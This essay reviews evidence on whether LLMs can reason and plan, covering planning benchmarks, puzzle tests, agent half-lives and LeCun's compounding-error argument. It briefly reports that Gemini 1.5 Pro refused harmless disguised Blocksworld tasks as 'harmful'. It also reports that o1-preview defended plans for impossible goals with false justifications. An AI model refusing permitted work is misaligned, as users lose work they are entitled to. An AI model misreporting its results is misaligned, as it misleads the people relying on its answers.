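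Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP and VNP are different (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*), so the Riemann proof was not a lucky accident. The conjecture that VP and VNP differ dates from the 1970s and says, roughly, that some simply defined quantities take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to calculate.

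The general claim that LLMs can't reason has failed, at least if reasoning means producing valid arguments for new conclusions. Arkoudas's hunch about the average engineer has also failed in mathematics.

### Easy questions that still caused trouble

In 2024 and 2025, several groups published evidence that LLMs were doing something shallower than their scores suggested. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in primary school mathematics questions, and accuracy fell. It fell much further when they added an irrelevant remark containing a number. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

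A rerun in March 2026 casts doubt on the second result. Apple hadn't released the questions with the added remarks, so Claude wrote new ones, and GPT-4o's accuracy again fell sharply. But many of the remarks weren't clearly irrelevant. For example, a question about a basketball player's points added that three of the player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points, not three, so a sensible student would change the total. A second model then removed every question with an ambiguous remark, which left only 117 of 945. On those, the remarks made no measurable difference, even for the same version of GPT-4o that Apple had tested.

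The rerun used LLMs to choose which questions to keep, and they may have removed the very questions whose remarks confuse LLMs. A different model kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for the first, but the fall in accuracy disappeared with either filter. Apple's result still looks like poor evidence that LLMs can't reason, since GPT-4o may simply have treated the remark as if it was there for a purpose.

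Apple researchers returned to the subject in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight.

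Critics pointed out that some of the test puzzles had no solution and that some answers may have been longer than the models could write. The first objection doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and the second matters less for eight discs than for very tall stacks. Other critics noted that many people also fail with eight discs. Marcus replied that human failure doesn't excuse the models, because we invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably.

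Occasional slips don't fully explain the result either. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255, about twice as many. If a model had the same small chance of a mistake at every move, a success rate of 75% with seven discs would fall to about 56% with eight, but the actual rate was close to zero. The failure hardest to excuse is that the models did no better when the researchers gave them the solution method to follow. However, a reader of Marcus's post reported getting a correct solution and working code for eight discs from a small Google model. An LLM that can write such code has the method in some form, even if it can't work through 255 moves without running the program.

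For the sceptical paper *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (July 2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers to make each one trivial. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

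The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two colours must both be at zero, so two of the starting numbers would have to differ by a multiple of 3, but the differences are 2, 2 and 4. The easy version has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

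The models did well on the original puzzles and badly on the easy ones, where they often repeated steps from the harder solution. Every model did better when Malek and colleagues kept the easy logic but changed the story, for example to football fans who switch teams. So the models could do the reasoning, but their memory of a famous puzzle interfered with it. This is good evidence for a modest version of the theory in *Faith and Fate*: the LLMs of early 2025 sometimes matched a problem to a familiar one instead of reading it carefully. People do this too, though probably not on puzzles this easy.

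### Whether a right answer is enough

Some researchers accept the scores and still doubt that LLMs reason. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. Models had reached 80% on 27 of them, and only two of the other 25 dated from before 2024. Deveci and Ataman suspect that contamination explains part of the high scores, because scores often drop when a new benchmark comes out. That is a reasonable worry about benchmarks, but a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found.

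The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. The Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary form, so it does badly by that standard for now. But their objection is about what mathematicians gain from a proof, and a student who hands in a valid but unreadable proof has still reasoned.

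Arkoudas's own definition is more useful here. It requires a conclusion to be justified by steps that each follow from earlier ones. A proof that passes Lean's checks meets this standard more strictly than almost anything mathematicians write by hand. He also accepted comparing an LLM with an engineer by the solutions they produce, however differently they arrive at them. By that test, the LLMs of 2026 can reason, even if they sometimes fail at things a child can do.

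A sceptic can still say that none of this is real reasoning. The dispute over planning is partly about whether a reasoning model's intermediate text reflects what the model actually does. Arkoudas goes further, writing in a footnote that only brains, or systems with the same causal powers, can have genuine mental states. If reasoning requires such states, the claim that GPT-4 can't reason is untestable, because no proof or puzzle score could show that an LLM reasons.

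## "Language models cannot plan"

Planning is easier to test than reasoning in general, because a program can check whether a plan works. In September 2023, Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that LLMs only appear to plan. GPT-4 did so badly on his test that the argument was convincing at the time. Reasoning models have since done far better on harder versions of it.

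### "Universal approximate retrieval"

Kambhampati argued in *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, a column for Communications of the ACM, that nothing in the training or use of LLMs suggests they can do principled reasoning, which often requires a difficult search through possibilities. He thought they do "universal approximate retrieval", roughly meaning that they can produce something close to what they have read on almost any subject.

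He compared this to the old job interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested reasoning when it was first asked, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised on lists of interview questions.

Kambhampati also thought that people mistake knowledge about planning for a plan. An LLM can easily list what a wedding involves, but a workable plan also has to handle steps that interfere with each other. He found that many papers claiming that LLMs could plan had either used tasks where such interference hardly matters or left a person to resolve the conflicts.

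He rejected three ways of rescuing the LLMs:

- Fine-tuning, which means further training on solved planning problems, might well raise the scores. Kambhampati wrote that this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory.
- A person can keep prompting until the plan is right, but then the person may be doing the planning. He compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.
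- An LLM can criticise its own plans, but this only helps if it is better at checking than at producing them. Checking a solution is often less work than finding one, but Kambhampati saw no reason to think this helps a system that is only guessing.

The problem with the argument about fine-tuning is that if any success that follows training counts as retrieval, no score could show that an LLM plans. But Kambhampati also had a test that could distinguish planning from retrieval, at least roughly.

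### A three-block problem in disguise

The test uses Blocksworld, a standard set of planning tasks about stacking blocks with one hand. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top.

Suppose C is on top of A, and B is on the table by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps and builds the tower from the bottom, putting B on C before putting A on B. If the hand moves C out of the way and puts A on B first, it can't then pick up B to put it on C, because A is on top of B.

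| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The right-hand column comes from Mystery Blocksworld, a version in which Kambhampati's group replaced the names with misleading ones. The goal becomes "A craves B" and "B craves C", but the prompt still gives all the rules. For example, an LLM may "attack" an object only if the object has "province" and "planet" and there is "harmony". These terms mean that the block is clear, the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. A third version uses random strings, so "pick up" becomes u64y1a9apusmslxb.

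All three versions are logically the same, and a conventional planner solves them equally easily because it ignores what the names mean. An LLM that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks can use little of that text when the names are changed.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results on 600 tasks from PlanBench, the group's planning benchmark, each with three to five blocks. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the ordinary tasks (34.3%) and 26 of the disguised ones (4.3%). Without an example, it solved 210 ordinary tasks and one disguised task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt any of the disguised tasks, on the grounds that answering would be harmful.

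A lower score on disguised tasks doesn't prove that an LLM can't plan, since people would also find it harder to keep track of "province" and "pain" than of blocks on a table. So Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a key that translated every disguised term back into blocks. LLMs are good at translation, so one that could plan should have recovered most of its ordinary score, but GPT-4 scored only 10%. This result is probably the best evidence for Kambhampati's view of the LLMs of 2023.

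### o1-preview

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview within a week of its release in September 2024. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, later added results for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Tasks solved out of 600 | Blocksworld | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one example | 206 | 26 | not reported |
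| Llama 3.1 405B, no example | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview, no example | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no example | 582 | 256 | not reported |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planner | 600 | 600 | 600 |

o1-preview was still unreliable. On 110 larger tasks, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. When the researchers gave it 100 tasks with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a complete but useless plan for 54. It sometimes defended these plans with odd excuses. In one case, it argued that a goal counted as achieved because it had been true at some point along the way.

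Running o1-preview was also expensive. A hundred tasks cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer for almost nothing and took about a quarter of a second per task.

By late 2025, some models could solve nearly all of these small tasks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without help on four sets of PlanBench tasks, including two with disguised names. Not every recent model did as well on its own. GPT-5.4 did much worse without help than with a conventional planner.

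### 360 new tasks

PlanBench had been public since 2022, so later models may have trained on it. Corrêa and colleagues avoided this by generating 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. The tasks were also much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each LLM got one attempt per task, with a prompt that included the rules, solved examples from two other domains, and a list of common mistakes.

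The table compares two LLMs with Scorpion Maidu, the conventional planner that did best overall.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: stacking blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: sandwiches for children with allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: robots painting a floor | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
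| Miconic: taking passengers up and down in a lift | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: planetary exploration | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: pushing boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collecting tools to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: delivering packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks when the names were random, so it still depended a good deal on the original names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer.

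The LLMs were strongest in domains where the same few actions repeat, such as making sandwiches. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch, which takes some unnecessary moves but works for any number of blocks. Gemini was much weaker than the planners at coordinating rovers.

Gemini's lead over the planners is also less impressive than the totals suggest. Corrêa and colleagues ran two other planners, and each did better than Scorpion Maidu in some domains. Between them, the three planners solved at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini's 245.

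The planners also needed far fewer computing resources. Each used a single processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and typically finished a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that LLMs use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, so an LLM would be a strange choice for a factory that already has a formal description of its planning problem. But many real problems have no such description, and an LLM can at least start from ordinary language.

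Gemini's traces (the intermediate text it wrote before answering) show that it often recognised the domain from the rules alone, despite the random names. This happened in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. In the domains it recognised, it could have used strategies it remembered from training.

The disguise lowered Gemini's score by seven tasks both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in those it didn't (from 141 to 134). If memory explained Gemini's success, the score should have fallen more in the domains it didn't recognise. The equal drops suggest that it could work from unfamiliar rules without recognising the problem.

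### Did more size and data fix it?

In October 2023, LeCun said that making LLMs bigger and giving them more data would not fix their trouble with planning. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is not a reasoning model, and it solved none of Corrêa's disguised tasks, which supports LeCun's claim. GPT-5, released four months later, solved 152 of them. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely reason is its training on problems that require reasoning.

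The PlanBench results are similar. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large LLM from LeCun's company, solved 376 of the 600 ordinary tasks, far more than GPT-4, but only 5 of the disguised ones. Larger models and more data seem to have helped mainly with the ordinary tasks, which LLMs could partly solve from memorized training data.

GPT-4.1's score of zero may understate what LLMs without reasoning training can do, because the tasks were so hard. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested another such model, the Chinese LLM Qwen 2.5-72B from 2024, on 40 small Blocksworld tasks. The model solved 27 with the normal names and 16 with meaningless ones. None of these tasks needed more than ten steps, and the prompt told the model to work through each change before answering. So LLMs without reasoning training could do a little planning even when the names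 were meaningless.

LeCun's remark has held up if it means that size and data alone would not be enough. It doesn't follow that LLMs needed a different design, since GPT-5 still writes one token at a time. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift domain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors must build up with every word.

### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked. Optimal planning requires the shortest possible plan and is much harder. They write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

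*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro followed the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision" on large Blocksworld tasks, while a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of them.

Their tasks were a special case, though. In the main experiments, no two blocks needed for the goal started in the same tower, which makes the length of the shortest plan easy to calculate:

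shortest plan = 2 × (blocks to clear away) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

Removing a block that is in the way takes two actions, and so does moving each goal block after the first into place. In one example, the goal was to put one block on another, with seven blocks on top of the first and three on top of the second. The shortest plan therefore had 22 actions, 20 to remove the ten blocks in the way and 2 to put the first block on the second. Once a model has found this method, the main difficulty is keeping track of a long list of blocks.

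Even so, Gemini found valid plans for only about 58% of the tasks in the set that increased the number of goal blocks, and shortest plans for 21%. When each tower had two goal blocks, it found shortest plans for 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The conventional planner had only 60 seconds per task, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed half an hour. The results show that an LLM can sometimes find very long optimal plans for an easy kind of task. It is still unknown whether LLMs can plan optimally in general.

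### Tests that LLMs still failed

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 conclude that LLMs plan badly. Their dates can be misleading, because some tested models that were already old.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) breaks planning into eight smaller skills and tests each one. One question describes some trucks and packages, then asks which facts would become true or false if someone loaded a given package into a given truck. o1-preview got 89% on this kind of question and 80% on choosing a next action that leads towards the goal, but 66% or less on the other six skills. o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, did better than o1-preview only at finding the first unworkable step in a plan, where it got 78%.

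The paper, revised in February 2026, says that even frontier models have "a long way to go". But o1-preview was nearly a year and a half old by then. The scoring was also strict. A model got no credit for listing the actions possible in a situation unless it listed all of them and nothing else. That rule makes sense for a component of a planner, because the planner needs the whole list, but a model can fail the test and still find good plans.

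*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested newer models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid to put them in order. The puzzle can always be solved in 31 moves or fewer. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B each tried 50 puzzles without tools. GPT-5-Thinking had the best result without extra attempts, solving 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a search method. Feedback and up to three more attempts raised this to 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle without extra attempts.

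In another experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves. None of them solved a single puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking went back to an earlier position every time. But each request showed the model only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and a person who remembered only that much would probably go round in circles too. The 30% result is better evidence, and it is poor for a model that solved more than half of Corrêa's tasks. One possible reason is that Blocksworld has a simple method that always works, while sliding one tile in the 8-puzzle often disturbs tiles that were already in place.

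*SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) found a similar weakness in simplified Sokoban puzzles, where reasoning models got steadily worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves.

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models or settings on 467 tasks that were more ordinary than PlanBench's, such as scheduling shifts, grouping students and allocating materials. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met every requirement on 63% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 53%. On average, they met 92% and 88% of the individual requirements, so a typical failure was a nearly correct plan, though a single missed requirement could still leave a hospital ward without a nurse.

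Another LLM did the marking, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how well people do on the same tasks. They also generated the tasks with a process that made them harder whenever a smaller model solved one. The 63% therefore shows that GPT-5.4 is unreliable on difficult tasks, but not how often it would fail at an average person's scheduling problem.

Together, these studies are good evidence against trusting an LLM's plan without checking it. They are weaker evidence that LLMs can't plan, because most of the reasoning models solved a fair number of the problems. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

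### Is the intermediate text thought?

Gemini's traces on planning tasks often look like someone thinking aloud, listing the blocks in the way, going through the plan, and checking it for mistakes. Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading this text as thought. They call it a "derivational trace" instead of a "chain of thought", partly because of how DeepSeek trained R1.

During that training, R1 wrote several attempts at each problem, and a program checked only the final answers. The training then made the successful attempts more likely, including whatever text came before the answer. This process did not require that text to be correct or to describe how the model reached its answer. Text that looks like reasoning may help even if it does neither, and users may trust a wrong answer more if it comes with a convincing explanation.

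Bohnet and colleagues interpret the traces more literally. When Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of intermediate text for each step of the shortest possible plan, regardless of the plan's length. They think this strongly supports the idea that the model simulates the task one step at a time.

The steady ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that drafted its plan before answering would also write more for a longer plan. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that the model was repeating a pattern, and they had access only to summaries of the traces. Valmeekam and colleagues found that the length of o1-preview's hidden text didn't follow the amount of searching a task required. This finding and the steady ratio would both make sense if the models mostly write out a plan as they go and do little searching.

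The dispute also affects some of the evidence in the models' favour. Corrêa and colleagues used traces to decide which disguised domains Gemini had recognised. If the traces don't reliably show what the model is doing, Gemini may have recognised Rovers or Spanner without mentioning it. The number of valid plans doesn't depend on the traces, since the checking program looks only at the plan.

### Does a new name for the models save the claim?

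When o1-preview did much better than GPT-4, Valmeekam and colleagues called it a "Large Reasoning Model" and described it as fundamentally different from earlier LLMs. On this view, Kambhampati was right that LLMs can't plan, and OpenAI had built a different kind of system. This view has some justification, because his 2023 argument was partly about how LLMs were trained, and o1-preview was trained differently.

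But OpenAI had published very little about o1, so the group was guessing about how it worked. DeepSeek was more open about R1, and in 2025 Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that training of this kind leaves a model with the same architecture as any other LLM. R1 produces each token the same way other LLMs do, but differs in which tokens it is likely to produce. Some systems also generate many answers and use a separate procedure to choose one, and calling those a new kind of system is more reasonable.

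In 2025 they explained R1's success by saying that its training gradually compiles "reasoning into retrieval". A checking program identifies the good answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones straight away. They add that it is still unsettled whether reasoning models have moved beyond retrieval. Kambhampati made a similar argument about fine-tuning in 2023, and the same objection applies to both. Years of chess practice also turn a person's slow reasoning into quick recognition, and we still say that the person can play chess. If retrieval can produce valid plans of several hundred steps for new tasks, it is not clear what an LLM would have to do differently to count as planning.

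The fairest test of this claim is the one Kambhampati chose himself, which disguised the names in the tasks to find out whether GPT-4 was planning or remembering. GPT-4 failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360 much harder tasks under a similar disguise, nearly as many as the best single planner. The claim that LLMs can't plan has therefore *failed* if reasoning models count as LLMs, as they do for most people, including Corrêa and colleagues. If the claim covers only LLMs without reasoning training, it has mostly *held*, but the leading companies had moved beyond such models by 2025.

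The verdict on Kambhampati's column as a whole is *mixed*. His description of GPT-4 was accurate. His doubts about self-criticism now look too strong, since the models in Corrêa's study produced very long plans without mistakes or outside help. But those doubts were partly right, since o1-preview output justifications for impossible plans.

Kambhampati was right that an LLM can't guarantee a correct plan. In 2026, *Planning in the LLM Era*, by Katz, Kokel and colleagues, still objected that when an LLM generates plans directly, there is no guarantee that a plan will work or that the LLM will find one if it exists. Kambhampati's solution was to let an LLM suggest plans and have a reliable program check them. This approach had already reached 82% accuracy on some of the PlanBench Blocksworld tasks before o1-preview came out, and he and his colleagues later found that it also made o1's results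 more accurate.

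## Errors that accumulate with every word

LeCun had a short mathematical argument that autoregressive LLMs were "doomed": every token brings a small risk of ruining the answer, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), he had a slide with that title at the NYU debate in March 2023. He also reportedly predicted that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use such models. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion follows only if LLMs can't recover from their mistakes.

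### The formula

LeCun's lecture slides show all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. If each token has a probability e of taking the text out of that part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

At e = 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 69 tokens, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 4 times in 100,000. At e = 0.1%, the same answer is correct 37% of the time, and at 0.01% it is correct 90% of the time. The result depends heavily on e, but the slide gives no value for it, only the claim that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In *Objective-Driven AI*, Demin recorded the same formula from a keynote LeCun gave in July 2023.

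Brando Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the chance of an error is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. By September 2025, LeCun's slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", the marketing news site PPC Land reported, but it still included the claim that the problem wasn't fixable.

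The first assumption is doubtful because some tokens are much riskier than others. Choosing the wrong method can ruin the rest of a proof, while finishing a common word almost never causes a problem.

The third assumption matters most. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the text is either on track or off track. At each token, text that is on track goes off with probability e, and text that is off track gets back with probability r. After n tokens,

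P(on track) = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

If r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. Otherwise the second term shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer while the first stays the same, so the chance of being on track levels off.

| Chance of repair per token (e = 1%) | On track after 100 tokens | On track after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
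| 5% | 83% | 83% |

Even when repairs are ten times rarer than errors, the chance of success at 1,000 tokens is about 2,000 times higher than with no repairs. But a text that is on track at the end can still contain false sentences earlier on, which is acceptable in a maths problem where only the final answer counts but not in a medical leaflet.

LeCun could reply that when a model corrects a mistake, its text never left the correct part of the tree, because a right answer was still possible. That would preserve the formula, but e would then cover only errors that make a right answer impossible, which may be extremely rare. He would need a separate reason to think such errors are common.

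### Replies in 2023

Some people replied online that spring that LLMs could already correct themselves. When a model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes gave a wrong answer and then corrected it, so its chance of being right could go up as the text got longer. Others pointed out that evolution and science also produce errors at every stage, but natural selection and experiments remove many of them.

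One defender of LeCun's argument gave a better version of it. An LLM learns by imitating human text, and its own text always differs slightly from what a person would write. Over a long text, these differences can lead it into situations unlike anything in its training data, where it has no examples of how to recover. The defender had GPT-4 play chess against a strong chess program. GPT-4 played well at first, but 25 moves into the game it suggested three moves, all illegal.

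This version also explains why LLMs' grammar rarely breaks down. The internet is full of small mistakes followed by correct sentences, so a model can learn to continue correctly after a mistake. The defender expected LLMs to have much more trouble with scientific papers, because scientists seldom publish the mistakes they made along the way.

The worry that errors would accumulate was reasonable for models that had only learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning is different because the model trains on its own attempts, including ones where it goes wrong and recovers. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers had proposed it in 2015 as a remedy for a very similar problem.

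### A half-life for AI agents

The best evidence for something like LeCun's formula came from agents. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked at how often agents completed 170 tasks, mostly in software, that the research organisation METR had timed by how long people needed for them. The results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time. If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

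S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, it was 59 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the model would succeed at a two-hour task about 25% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks about one seventieth as long as the half-life, or 50 seconds.

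This is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens. Ord thought the pattern suggested that a long task consists of many smaller ones that all have to go right, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. So LeCun was partly right about those agents. But the half-life was doubling every seven months, and the formula allows e to keep falling.

People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant risk of failure would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but this seems to be a slip. Twelve hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half, which gives 0.4%, so people exceeded the constant-risk prediction by even more than he thought.

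In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the new analysis and gave up his constant rate. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already given a reason for doubt. The tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time, while a constant risk predicts about three times.

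However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. It would complete 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks. A constant risk of failure across all tasks would give 25% at two hours, so someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the risk falls after the first hour, even though it is constant within every task.

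Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like Hamilton's can't show whether the risk decreases during a task, however good the data are. Running each task more than once helps. An agent that completes half of the one-hour tasks may have an even chance on each, in which case two runs would both succeed on 25% of them, or it may always complete the same half, in which case both runs would succeed on 50%.

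METR's repeated runs of a task gave the same result much more often than chance would predict, so tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. After allowing for this, Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, it seemed to rise. In the second release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people doing the tasks or estimated the times. Zhao adds that the apparent rise could also mean that long tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests. It is still unclear how the risk changes.

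### Running totals and a million moves

Sinha and colleagues tested long tasks more directly. They gave LLMs a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure means the model made a mistake in carrying out a simple instruction.

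Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without intermediate work, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Its error rate also rose as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more often a model got turn 100 wrong. Larger models did better with a long record, but not with one full of errors. LeCun's assumption that errors are independent was too optimistic for these models, because one mistake made the next more likely.

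The reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked on each turn without seeing their intermediate text from earlier turns, which may have helped.

Sinha and colleagues also gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without intermediate work, no model managed more than six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 was equally likely to go wrong at every step, it made a mistake that spoiled the total about once in 10,000 steps. The task is artificial, and a model can add numbers in any order, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 could take 2,000 steps that each depend on the last. Its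 plan of more than 1,000 steps is better evidence that it can handle long chains of dependent steps.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Claude had failed at the same puzzle with eight discs. Each call to an LLM produced a single move, and the prompt included only the information needed for that move. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other, and it threw out badly formatted answers because they were more likely to be wrong.

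If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, the right move wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If a model picks the right move 99% of the time and there is no voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. If each move is put to a vote and the winning move needs a lead of three votes, the chance is about 34%. With a lead of four, it is about 99%. The actual system made every move correctly, using fairly small ordinary LLMs rather than reasoning models.

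The researchers had to divide the task into steps themselves, which is hard to do for most real work. Voting also fails when the most common answer is wrong. But the LLMs were ordinary autoregressive models, and only the program around them was new.

Miranda thinks the important comparison is between an LLM with a reliable checker and one without. He proposes using Lean to measure the difference but reports no results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, has 17 million lines, and a process with even a tiny chance of an unrepairable error on each line would almost never have passed Lean's checks.

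LeCun's argument was partly right. When a model can't check its work and one mistake ruins the result, long tasks fail much more often than short ones, and an agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time may be reliable only on tasks that take a minute. But he was wrong to conclude that this couldn't be fixed without a major redesign. He based that conclusion on the models' architecture, but whether a model can recover from a bad token depends on its training and the tools around it.

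### "Nobody in their right mind"

The exact wording of LeCun's forecast that people would stop using these models is harder to establish. The forecast comes from a talk at Northeastern University in May 2023. Notes by the blogger bitdribble record a "bold prediction" that in five years "no one in their right mind will use them", because better systems will have replaced them.

In the university's own report, Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, the only five-year remark comes from the host, Usama Fayyad, who said some researchers might find these tools boring in five years, when better ones had come out. The report also quotes LeCun as saying "doomed to failure in the long-run", but he was talking about the cost of paying people to prepare data and rate answers.

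LeCun probably did make the forecast. The prediction that better systems would replace autoregressive LLMs within five years also appears in a ChatGPT-written summary that a viewer posted on the page for the recording, Northeastern University's *Yann LeCun, Chief AI Scientist at Meta AI* (2023). LeCun made much the same bet in June 2023, in his interview before the Munk Debate. His exact words are less certain, although he later used nearly the same ones.

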